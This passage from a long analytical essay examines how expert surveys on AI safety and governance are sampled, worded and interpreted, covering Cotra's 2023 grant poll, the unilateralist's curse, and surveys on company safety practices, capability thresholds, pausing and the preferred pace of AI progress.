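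An organiser replied that some selection was fair for a meeting about existential risk. The organiser conceded that the programme included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some guests had answered the survey after reading them. But soon after the memos went up, the organisers began ranking them by the guests' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners rose to the top, while some of those the organisers had first recommended did less well. Many guests had surely thought about these questions before. The organiser believed that many had also answered before reading the memos or seeing the full programme, but did not have complete data.

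The votes show that the guests liked those memos, but this could be because the memos persuaded them or because the organisers had invited people who already agreed. It would be more useful to know when each person answered. If guests who answered early rated human takeover as highly as those who answered late, the memos probably made little difference. That comparison still wouldn't show whether the choice of guests affected the results.

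Another commenter listed five schools of thought that Jan's description leaves out:

- the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is unusually pessimistic about surviving advanced AI
- Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems
- academic researchers in machine learning
- people who study safety as a problem of many interacting AI systems and of society and politics
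- people around Anthropic, whom the commenter considered more favourable to racing ahead

A guest at the meeting thought that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. These gaps are serious for a survey about help or harm. Pause AI and the people around Anthropic probably disagree about whether a slowdown would help, so leaving out either group removes some of the disagreement the survey should measure.

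The same commenter was more worried about averaging. The commenter argued that each school has only a few leading thinkers, and that a gathering the size of the summit mixes their answers with those of many others. The commenter proposed judging diversity instead by whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school, and expected the summit to score somewhere in the middle. Even a summit that passes this test can produce a misleading average, because five strong critics among 59 respondents barely change it.

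People also select themselves into or out of the field before anyone is invited. As the commenter titotal observed, people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career in AI safety, and those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting. The summit guests' median estimate of the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 was 25%. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers answered extinction-related questions, and their median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. The questions in the two surveys differ in wording and time period, so the choice of people doesn't explain the whole gap.

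Such a gap can also appear within AI safety. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of the risk than the other respondents did. Inviting a few more or fewer people from that institute would have changed the average.

### Hand-picked, balanced or open to all

A *purposive sample* consists of people the researchers pick for their expertise. Aird and Räuker used one, as did Schuett and colleagues, who wrote to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society and received 51 responses. GovAI's *New Survey* names the 33 respondents who agreed to be listed. The method excludes people who know nothing about the subject, but also experts the researchers haven't heard of or don't think highly of, so it often makes the field look more united than it is. Researchers can reduce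 this problem by asking each respondent to nominate a knowledgeable person who disagrees with them, and inviting that person too.

*Quotas* fix in advance how many respondents come from each school of thought. They usually make the measured disagreement larger, and a made-up example shows by how much. Suppose there are two schools of thought on chip export controls. One rates them +1 on average and the other −1, and within each school the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If 90% of respondents come from the favourable school, the overall average is +0.8 and the standard deviation is

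√(0.5² + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.78.

With equal quotas, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is

√(0.5² + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.12.

The field appears to have gone from mildly in favour to evenly split, although nobody has changed their mind, because the researcher invited a different mix of the two sides. The same could happen to the summit's score for misaligned AI, which depends on how many guests expected AGI by 2032. A survey that uses quotas should therefore report the average for each school, and give a reason for the weights in any overall average.

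The researcher must also decide what counts as a school. Recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents of export controls guarantees a split over export controls, so the result would only reflect how the researcher chose the sample. It is better to sort people by something that underlies their answers, such as their theory of victory. Aird pointed out that the October 2022 export controls probably help if the plan is for the United States and its allies to prevent unsafe AI development, but may hurt if the plan is an international monitoring regime, because they raise tension with China. He and Räuker had asked respondents about theories of victory, but not to rate the goals separately under each one.

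Such quotas could use a newer list of plans. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine ways the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI and judge, from their own analysis rather than a survey, which policy aims each would favour. They found better cybersecurity at AI companies desirable in almost all nine, and a larger American lead over China less valuable in those that try to preserve an international balance of power. A survey with quotas could test whether supporters of each plan rate the policies as Delaney and colleagues expect.

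In an *open invitation*, anyone who sees the survey can answer. This can bring in schools of thought that the researchers overlooked, but without a list of invited people they can't calculate a response rate. People with strong feelings are more likely to take part, and a campaign group can ask its members to answer. The spread of answers may then be too wide, or too narrow if one group dominates.

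An open survey is most useful alongside a chosen panel that answers the same questions. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put their questions to 14 alignment researchers before opening them to readers of an online forum, and planned to publish a comparison. If one group is divided and the other is not, the amount of disagreement depends on whom one asks. But each member of a 14-person panel accounts for about 7 percentage points of the result, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

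## Polling experts before one funding decision

In the late summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked 47 experts whether a grant programme she wanted to launch would do more good or more harm. The programme would pay researchers to measure what large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do in the real world. Better measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would allow precautions that apply once a system reaches a certain level of ability. But they could also speed up AI development by revealing commercial uses that attract investment or helping researchers improve their designs faster.

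Cotra thought the benefits outweighed the harm, but she worried that she might be the only one who thought so. If many people can each launch a project alone, the most optimistic of them will launch it, even when the others are right to think it harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and proposed a majority vote as one remedy. Cotra ran her poll to find out whether most informed people would want to stop her.

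### The questions and the answers

She published the method and results in November 2023, in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (an RFP is a request for proposals). Everyone she invited was fairly senior and had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to cover the main schools of thought, including academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave some weight to the size of each. The invitation included a one-page case for and against the programme and an optional four-page description of the projects she expected to fund. She also asked respondents to name people or schools she had missed, and nobody did.

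Thirty people answered, a response rate of 64%. Cotra first asked for their initial instinct, before deep thought or deference to anyone else. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 were torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no particular instinct. She then asked how independent their views on the subject were, from 1 ("almost entirely deferring to others") to 5 ("a very well-developed independent view"), and 25 people chose 4 or 5.

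For the main question, respondents gave their overall verdict on whether the programme would be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost. Eleven answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". At least nine of the 25 favourable verdicts therefore came from people whose first instinct was not favourable. They may have thought the matter through or given weight to what colleagues believed, since an overall verdict allows for both.

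### How sure "positive" is

The answer options measured confidence relative to each respondent's own habits. "Positive" meant that the respondent was about as confident as they ever got on debated questions of AI strategy, and "lean positive" meant they were less confident than that. Cotra wrote in the instructions that someone who puts the chance of harm at 55%, and never goes much above 55% on such questions, should answer "negative". A "positive" answer can likewise mean that the respondent saw a 55% chance that the programme does good.

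The answers can rank respondents' confidence in the wrong order. A cautious respondent who never goes above 55% on AI strategy should answer "positive" if they think the programme is 55% likely to help, while a bolder one who sometimes reaches 90% should answer "lean positive" if they think it is 70% likely to help. So the 11 people who answered "positive" were not necessarily more confident than the 14 who answered "lean positive".

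Cotra chose this scale to allow for differences in people's general confidence, and it shows whether respondents found this question clearer than other disputes in the field. It is less useful for estimating expected value, because the poll had no question about the size of the benefit or the harm. With a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of harming, the expected value is negative if the possible harm is a quarter larger than the possible benefit, yet a respondent with those beliefs could still answer "positive".

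### The published reasons

Eight respondents let Cotra publish their ratings, and four of them also let her publish their comments. The only person who leaned negative was not among the eight, so readers can't find out what that person's concerns were.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea", although he rated his independence at 5. He thought tests of AI systems had a good chance of creating a false sense of security and failing to measure the real problems. Even if they did measure those problems, he saw no workable plan for responding once dangerous abilities appeared. He accepted that some visibility into those abilities was probably necessary. He thought measurement could help a lot if done well and hurt a lot if done badly, and he could not tell which this programme would do. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on AI capabilities.

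Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned in favor of the funding as long as it went to smaller projects. He thought projects that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good on balance, but that it would be bad to fund something like a $5 million training run to make language models better at acting on their own in game environments.

The other two answered "positive". Jonathan Uesato said he would be even more confident about tests for dangerous abilities, which are more focused on safety and do less to advance AI in general. Daniel Kokotajlo was "not confident" that the programme would do net good, only as confident as he ever was about AI strategy. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. That doubt might have lowered his rating if he had not been told to ignore opportunity cost.

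Open Philanthropy went ahead and published a call for tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. In the call, it acknowledged the risk of acceleration and linked to the poll. It ruled out projects whose main aim was to build better agents, but accepted that some grantees might improve agents slightly while testing them. By July 2024 it had given out $25 million. A forum user later pointed out that two of the grants, worth about $1 million and $550,000, had gone to professors who also develop agents. Whether those grants meet Habryka's condition depends on how the professors spent the money. In 2023 he had only a description of likely projects to judge.

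Cotra told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that she was "pretty happy" with the results. The drawback she discussed was that a less painstaking approach might have funded twice as much work across more areas. That concern is about priorities and doesn't settle whether the grants sped up AI.

### What the 17 missing answers could change

Seventeen of the 47 people did not reply. Support among all 47 would be 53% (25 people) if all 17 opposed the programme, and 89% (42 people) if they all supported it. The same calculation for Rethink Priorities' survey gave a much wider range, because fewer than half the people invited had answered.

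Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general formula. If a share *r* of the people invited respond, and a share *m* of those respondents are in favour, then support among everyone invited lies between

*m* × *r* and (*m* × *r*) + (1 − *r*).

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. In Cotra's poll the width is 17/47, or 36 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski developed the method for election polls, where nonresponse is far more common. For a New York Times/Siena College poll in 2024, the pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. With no knowledge of how the others would vote, the range runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

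If a pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't answer and must give one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the possible range. For Cotra's poll that is 71%, which can be wrong by at most 18 points, while the 83% support among respondents could be as much as 30 points too high. The midpoint is a cautious figure rather than a best guess, because it counts half of the people who didn't answer as supporters regardless of what the respondents said.

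Cotra's own test was whether a majority would want to stop the programme, and even in the worst case fewer than half would. Counting all 17 non-respondents with the one person who leaned negative gives 18 of 47, or 38%. Adding the four who had no idea brings the total to 22, or 47%.

The bound covers only the people on the list. If Cotra had left out four opponents, the worst case would be 25 of 51 in favour, or 49%. The bound also assumes that the 30 respondents gave their real opinions.

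Nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply favored or opposed the plan. The invitation's subject line was a question about whether measuring AI capabilities is harmful, so people who feared harm had a particular reason to reply. But opponents who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy may have thought it safer not to reply.

### When the funder asks the questions

A commenter on the published results argued that an independent party should have designed and run the poll. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, and began her email with "I want to launch". The poll was also not anonymous, so she could see each person's answers.

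Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that potential grantees often fear that criticism could cost them funding, and that "by default, we do not get much pushback". One of their remedies was a regular survey of grantees with optional or mandatory anonymity.

Experiments show that a sponsor's name can change answers, at least among the general public. For *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009) surveyed 3,000 members of online panels, then invited them to an apparently unrelated survey a month later. They randomly attributed the second survey to one of three invented sponsors: a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence, or a centre for the study of crime. The sponsor made little difference to who took part, but people who thought the sponsor was the gun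 owners' coalition became less favourable to gun control than they had been in the first survey. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that respondents use the sponsor's identity to work out what a question means and what would be a useful answer.

The evidence on anonymity is more reassuring. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, a meta-analysis of postal surveys, found that response rates fell by two or three percentage points when researchers could identify the questionnaires, with no strong evidence that the answers became biased. This may not apply to Cotra's survey, because many of its respondents could expect to ask the sender for money, unlike most people who fill in postal questionnaires.

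In AI safety, people have suspected such effects but have not been able to isolate them. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey whose organiser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was known to think the risk high. He thought his known view might have influenced some of the answers, which were higher than those in a similar survey. But institute staff made up about 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, compared with 2% in the other survey, so the difference may have come from who answered.

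Cotra's result could hide a majority against the programme only if 15 of the 30 respondents had concealed their opposition out of politeness towards the funder. A smaller effect is easier to believe, such as a few people choosing "lean positive" when they had no idea. If ten of the 25 supporters had done so, only half of the respondents would actually have been in favour.

Some respondents also had close ties to Cotra or her employer. Muehlhauser was her colleague, and Paul Christiano is her husband. Christiano also ran the organisation that contained ARC Evals, a group already doing this kind of measurement. Cotra disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals from applying because of it. At least 23 of the other 28 respondents were in favour.

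An independent version of the poll could make several changes:

- An outside organisation would choose the list, after asking each school of thought to nominate people.
- A supporter and an opponent would each write half of the briefing, and the invitation would leave out the funder's own opinion.
- Only the outside organisation would see who gave which answer. The funder would get the totals and the reasons without names.
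- The organisation would publish the names of everyone it invited, so that readers could judge the panel without learning how any member had voted.

The published list matters because anonymity can make readers trust the answers less. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, which reported the answers from the 2026 summit, put little trust in experts who would not give their names. Respondents would still need to know that Open Philanthropy was the likely funder, because how well a programme works depends partly on who runs it. If Open Philanthropy paid the outside organisation, some readers would remain suspicious. AI Impacts conducted the survey by Grace and colleagues, but according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers raised concerns about the organisers' funding, part of which came from Open Philanthropy.

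### Majority, supermajority or veto

Before a poll can settle a decision, someone has to choose how many objections are enough to stop the project. The model that Bostrom and colleagues use shows why this choice matters. Suppose five people judge a project independently, and each estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1 or +1, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a beneficial one, or the reverse. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision under four rules.

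| Rule for five people | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can launch it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must approve | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.3% | 18% |
| Any one person can veto it | 0.01% | 58% |

When anyone can veto a project, the most pessimistic person decides, just as the most optimistic person decides when anyone can act alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that people who can each block a project should therefore raise their estimate of its benefit before deciding. A majority vote does well in the table because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it does less well when voters make the same mistake.

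Cotra's results would have led to different decisions under different rules. The programme would have won a simple majority of both the 30 respondents and all 47 people invited. It would have received the 20 votes needed for two-thirds of respondents, but not the 32 needed for two-thirds of everyone invited. A veto for anyone who leaned negative would have stopped it, but a veto only for a firm "negative" would not.

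How "no idea" answers are counted also matters. Cotra included the four people who gave that answer among the 29 who would not vote to stop the programme. Under her test, the programme could have gone ahead with 14 people in favour and 16 undecided. Requiring a majority in favour would have put the burden of proof on the funder instead.

Requiring a supermajority makes sense when the possible harm is larger than the benefit or can't be undone. If the harm would be four times the size of the benefit, a programme has positive expected value only if the chance of benefit is above 80%. But an 80% vote in favour doesn't show that the chance of benefit is that high. Thirty people who each thought the programme 55% likely to help would all vote for it. A funder in this position should ask the experts how likely and how large the benefit and harm would be, and use the vote as a check on its own judgement.

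Bostrom and colleagues' basic proposal gives a vote to everyone able to launch the project, which here would mean other funders. They also consider including everyone the project would affect, or anyone competent to judge it. Cotra's panel was a version of the last option. One argument for a wider vote is that some people are unable to launch a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. For example, a researcher might have avoided work on AI agents for fear of speeding up their development.

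Some people object to deferring to a vote at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that individuals who ignored the prevailing view have often done great good, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the majority might not have improved history on balance. Armstrong adds that society often catches mistakes later, as when drug trials reveal the side effects of a promising molecule. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and cases with a small chance of disaster, and that future AI fits all three.

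Cotra's poll partly meets the demand for specifics about harms, because it collected reasons along with votes. A funder can use those reasons to change a project before deciding whether to drop it. For example, a ban on large training runs would have dealt with Habryka's main worry, whatever share of the panel agreed with him.

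## Surveys of what AI companies should do

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts what the companies building advanced AI should do, and the experts agreed on nearly everything. One of them, Muehlhauser, had reported in 2021 that there was very little consensus on which goals in AI governance would help. These findings can both be right, because Muehlhauser was discussing strategy, such as whether AI progress should be faster or slower, while Schuett and colleagues asked about company practices, such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it. They also described most of these practices loosely enough for each respondent to picture a version they liked.

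### Fifty practices and little dissent

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey in April and May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people they invited rated up to 50 practices each. On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should adopt a given practice. Respondents disagreed in 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. The average rating was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to +2, and no practice averaged below zero.

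Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each of seven practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, and *red teaming*, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. The first three rows of this table show the statements with the least support, which were about coordination between companies and the pace of progress. The last two rows show related statements with much more support.

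| AI companies should… | Average | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notify other companies before deploying powerful models | 0.4 | 42.1% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| let other companies' researchers scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 0.7 | 59.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
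| share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 1.5 | 92.1% | 5.3% | 0% | 2.6% |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0% |

Notifying other companies was the only one of the 50 practices without majority support. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed, while 17 chose the midpoint or "I don't know". The three statements with the weakest support were all optional to rate, so fewer than 40 people rated each. The rule against jumps in capability had the highest share of opponents of any practice, at 16.2%, or six people.

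These respondents supported some forms of coordination. Nearly all wanted companies to tell one another about security threats, and 96% wanted them to report accidents and near misses to governments and to other AI companies. Those reports mostly concern things that have already gone wrong, whereas the less popular practices would give competitors advance notice of a product or access to it. Views on pace were similar. Respondents strongly supported stopping when a company finds a danger, but were much less supportive of a standing limit on how far ahead a new model may move.

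Company staff rated scrutiny by competitors higher than academics and people in civil society did, at an average of 1.2 compared with 0.3 and 0.2. They gave a lower rating to notifying governments before a release, at 0.5 compared with 1.5 and 1.0. But only 18 company employees and 12 academics and civil society staff rated scrutiny by competitors, and none of the differences between groups on individual practices was statistically significant.

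At a workshop held while the survey was open, 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to best practices. Some of these obstacles also apply to coordination. A company may be willing to give up profit for safety only if its competitors do the same, it may fear that a less responsible developer will overtake it, and antitrust law may forbid some kinds of cooperation. These are mostly doubts about feasibility, but the fear of being overtaken could also be a reason to expect harm, since a company that hears of a competitor's coming release might rush its own.

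Schuett and colleagues thought notification might be more feasible than respondents believed. They pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on the same day, and they doubted this was a coincidence. This is weak evidence for friendly coordination, because one company rushing to match the other's launch would have produced the same timing.

### Who answered, and where the statements came from

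Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) organised two reviews of the survey for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and summarised them in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Both reviewers rated the paper highly but gave reasons to discount the consensus.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the reviewer warned that the sample might contain too many safety-minded people. About half of the respondents worked for AI companies, but Schuett and colleagues had picked people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so these employees were more likely to be safety researchers than product managers. Eleven of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind.

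The second reviewer noted that some of the statements came from what AI companies were already doing or planning, so company staff were partly endorsing their own employers' practices. The results fit this explanation only in part. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all already doing red teaming and assessing risks before deployment, which were among the five highest-rated practices. But respondents also supported practices that no leading company seemed to have adopted. Between 79% and 86% wanted companies to have a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk and an internal audit team. The origin of the statements may therefore help explain the order of the ratings, but not why nearly all of them were high.

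A third objection explains that better. According to *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, which quotes both reviews, the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" because respondents did not face trade-offs. The reviewer who raised this objection asked whether they would still support red teaming or third-party audits that significantly delayed a product's release. Respondents could also agree with all 50 statements without saying which practices a company should adopt first.

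### How abstract wording hides disagreement

Schuett and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in their 2023 paper. They wrote that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, and called the result "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find practices with broad support, which others could then work out in detail and turn into standards or laws.

That is a reasonable use of the survey if the support lasts once the details are settled. Several statements contain a word that respondents can interpret differently. One is that companies should notify "appropriate" state actors before deploying powerful models. Suppose 50 experts all agree, but 20 have in mind a national AI safety institute, 15 an intelligence agency and 15 a United Nations body, and each thinks that notifying either of the others would do net harm. Once a legislator names the recipient, support falls from 100%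 to 40% for the safety institute or 30% for either of the others, so a majority expects harm whichever one the legislator picks.

Experts can also strongly agree with the statement that companies should pause when capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous while disagreeing about how dangerous that is. One expert might pause for a model that writes convincing phishing emails, and another only for a model that could design a pandemic virus.

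Even when experts agree on a measure, its details can take years to work out, as with third-party audits. In 2023, 98% of respondents agreed that AI companies should commission them. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still proposing how rigorous audits of the leading companies should work, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Dreksler also worked on the 2023 survey.

Agreement among experts is also weak evidence of what companies will do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of the three was among the five companies the 2023 questionnaire listed as examples of AGI labs.

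### More specific statements about thresholds

For their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about thresholds, which are points set in advance beyond which an AI system needs extra precautions. In the autumn of 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Of these, 166 took part and rated some or all of 98 statements.

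The experts agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56 on the same scale from −2 to +2), and that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54). On average, they disagreed that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and that there should be a single threshold for the computing power used in training (−0.53). Both of these statements exclude alternatives, through the words "solely" and "single", so experts in this field are evidently willing to reject a statement when agreeing would rule something out.

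Four statements about pausing development, one from the 2023 survey and three from this one, show how much support depends on the trigger.

| When companies should pause development | Published | Average |
|---|---|---|
| They detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | 2023 | 1.61 |
| The system crosses a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 2025 | 1.27 |
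| The system exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place | 2025 | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds determine whether to pause | 2025 | 0.50 |

The wording of the first two triggers nearly implies the answer, since it is hard to call a capability unacceptable and then object to stopping. The last trigger doesn't specify how high the threshold would be, and it was the second most divisive of the 98 statements. The top row comes from a different survey with different respondents, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other three. Those three come from the same survey, although fewer people rated its later questions.

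Respondents disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model (average 0.28, standard deviation 0.97). They broadly agreed that such a threshold should not be used alone to determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable (1.20). They agreed less strongly with using one to pick out systems for closer inspection (0.68). They also disagreed about whether open models, which anyone can download, should have separate thresholds, and whether AI companies should have the main responsibility for finding adequate safeguards.

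Schuett, Choi and colleagues also ran a public consultation, in which 45 people gave written answers. Supporters of compute thresholds said that these were easy to measure and could apply before a model was trained. Critics answered that compute is a poor guide to danger, and that developers can get around a fixed threshold as they learn to build capable models with less compute. Some feared that regulators would watch models above the threshold and neglect dangerous ones below it. This last concern suggests that a threshold could do harm, while the other criticisms mostly suggest that it would be ineffective.

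Respondents from private companies rated several of the more specific proposals lower than other respondents did. They gave an average rating of −0.17 to using compute thresholds to select systems for inspection, compared with 0.79 from everyone else. They gave 0.50 to telling an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33. In 2023, by contrast, staff of AI companies gave the highest average ratings of any group. One possible explanation is that people in industry readily support good practice that their own firms control but are warier of rules that involve a regulator. The two groups don't match exactly, though, because "private companies" is a wider category than AI developers.

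Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledged that they never asked respondents whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that their survey questions may have implied that they were. Some respondents questioned whether thresholds were suitable in their comments.

### Assuming that everything goes well

Uuk and colleagues came closer to asking about effects. Their 76 respondents judged 27 measures against four kinds of risk:

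- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattacks on infrastructure
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with other serious dangers to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Respondents rated three measures highest overall. The first combined reporting safety incidents with sharing security information, and 70% to 91% of respondents thought it would be effective, depending on the risk. The other two were risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86%) and third-party audits before deployment (62% to 87%). In 2023, 98% of respondents had agreed that companies should adopt each of these two. The lower figures suggest that experts are more selective when asked about a particular danger, though the two groups of experts also differed.

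Nonresponse leaves much more room for error here than in the 2023 survey. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the questionnaire, and another 29 started it but did not finish. If 87% of respondents agreed with a statement, the share of everyone invited who agree could be anywhere from 22% to 97%, by Dominitz and Manski's formula.

Respondents could choose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or select "I don't know" or "not feasible". An expert who expected a measure to do harm could say so only in the comment box.

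The instruction to assume a legal requirement, good execution and a competent regulator also ruled out many ways for a measure to do harm. For third-party audits, each part of the instruction removes a different worry:

- If the law requires audits, a careful company that waits for its auditor doesn't lose ground to a competitor under the same law that skips the audit.
- If companies and auditors do the work well, a superficial audit can't give false assurance, and the auditors don't leak the model.
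- If the regulator is competent, companies can't turn the audit into a rubber stamp.

Under the instructions, an expert who thinks good audits would reduce a risk should tick "strongly agree", even if they also think that bad audits would increase the risk and are much more likely.

Many experts consider at least one of the excluded problems likely. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported that regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, was one of the main concerns of the 350 experts it had surveyed about the future of AI. Several participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues said that the measures depended on big "ifs", and the researchers acknowledged that their assumption may have led them to overestimate the practical benefits.

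In their comments, respondents described some of the harms that the scale could not record. Some experts worried that risk assessments before training could become "security theatre", or that companies might use them to justify training dangerous models. Others thought they would favour large firms that can afford the compliance costs. One worry about releasing models in stages was that an uneventful early stage could give false assurance if testers had missed a major risk. Good execution would prevent some of these problems, but even a well-run assessment costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one.

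The way the measures were chosen also made agreement more likely. Uuk and colleagues looked for measures that could plausibly reduce risk, and for ones that experts had already recommended for dealing with similar risks. An early list of 37, which 15 people rated before a workshop, included a rule against deploying models far more capable than existing ones. The 27 measures in the survey itself did not include that rule, advance notice to other companies, or scrutiny by competitors, which were the three practices with the weakest support in 2023.

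### What agreement implies about help and harm

Agreement that companies "should" do something is still some evidence about whether it helps or harms. An expert who thought that third-party audits did more harm than good in every form would be unlikely to agree that companies should commission them, so when 50 of 51 respondents agree, very few of them can hold that view. Many might still oppose the kind of audit that a legislature is likely to adopt, because each respondent was free to imagine a better one.

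In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, agreement reflects a judgment about a measure's effect on four risks, not its overall effect. The instructions told respondents how well to assume the measure would work in practice. A respondent could agree that strict customer screening would make biological attacks less likely, yet believe it would do net harm by giving a few companies too much power over who may use advanced AI. Uuk and colleagues warned against reading agreement as endorsement, since they had not asked respondents to weigh costs or wider effects.

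In a separate question, respondents picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits. These choices are better evidence of priority than the ratings, because a respondent could give the same rating to all 27 measures.

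## Surveys on slowing AI, controlling compute and campaigning in public

Nearly all the experts asked about company practices supported audits and red teaming. AI researchers split almost evenly on whether AI progress should be faster or slower. The evidence on controlling computing power and on public campaigns is less direct, since much of it comes from questions about other topics.

### Faster, slower or the same

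In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. A random subset of 675 answered a question about which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full distribution of answers.

| Preferred speed | Share of the 675 |
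|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower progress. With 675 respondents, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points, so neither side has a clear lead.

Only 27% chose the current speed, but it would probably win a vote against either alternative. Those who want faster progress would presumably prefer the current speed to slowing down, and those who want slower progress would prefer it to speeding up. On that assumption, 65% prefer the current speed to slowing down and 62% prefer it to speeding up. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that most AI researchers reject slowing down or that most reject speeding up.

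Respondents had to assume that every project would change speed equally, so unless they ignored the instruction, fear that careless developers would overtake careful ones can't explain why 65% did not choose "slower". Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but other answers offer some clues. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones from AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If the 675 were typical of the whole group, at least 23% of respondents saw that much danger but did not choose "slower", since only 35% chose it.

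Many of them may have preferred more safety research instead. When Grace and colleagues asked another random subset how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% said more than it does now. By the same reasoning, at least about 35% wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

This question comes closer than most to measuring whether a slowdown would help or harm, because respondents compared outcomes without having to consider whether a slowdown was feasible or worth the effort. But respondents didn't say how much better their preferred speed would be, and the published answers have no "don't know" category, so some of the 27% in the middle may have been unsure.

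"Current speed" also meant the speed in October 2023. Someone who was content with that speed might want a slowdown now if AI progress has sped up since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 2023 answers appear to be the newest published.

### Who declined to answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society in the United States, declined. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many researchers declined for that reason and were less worried about AI than those who answered, the true share who want slower progress is below 35%.

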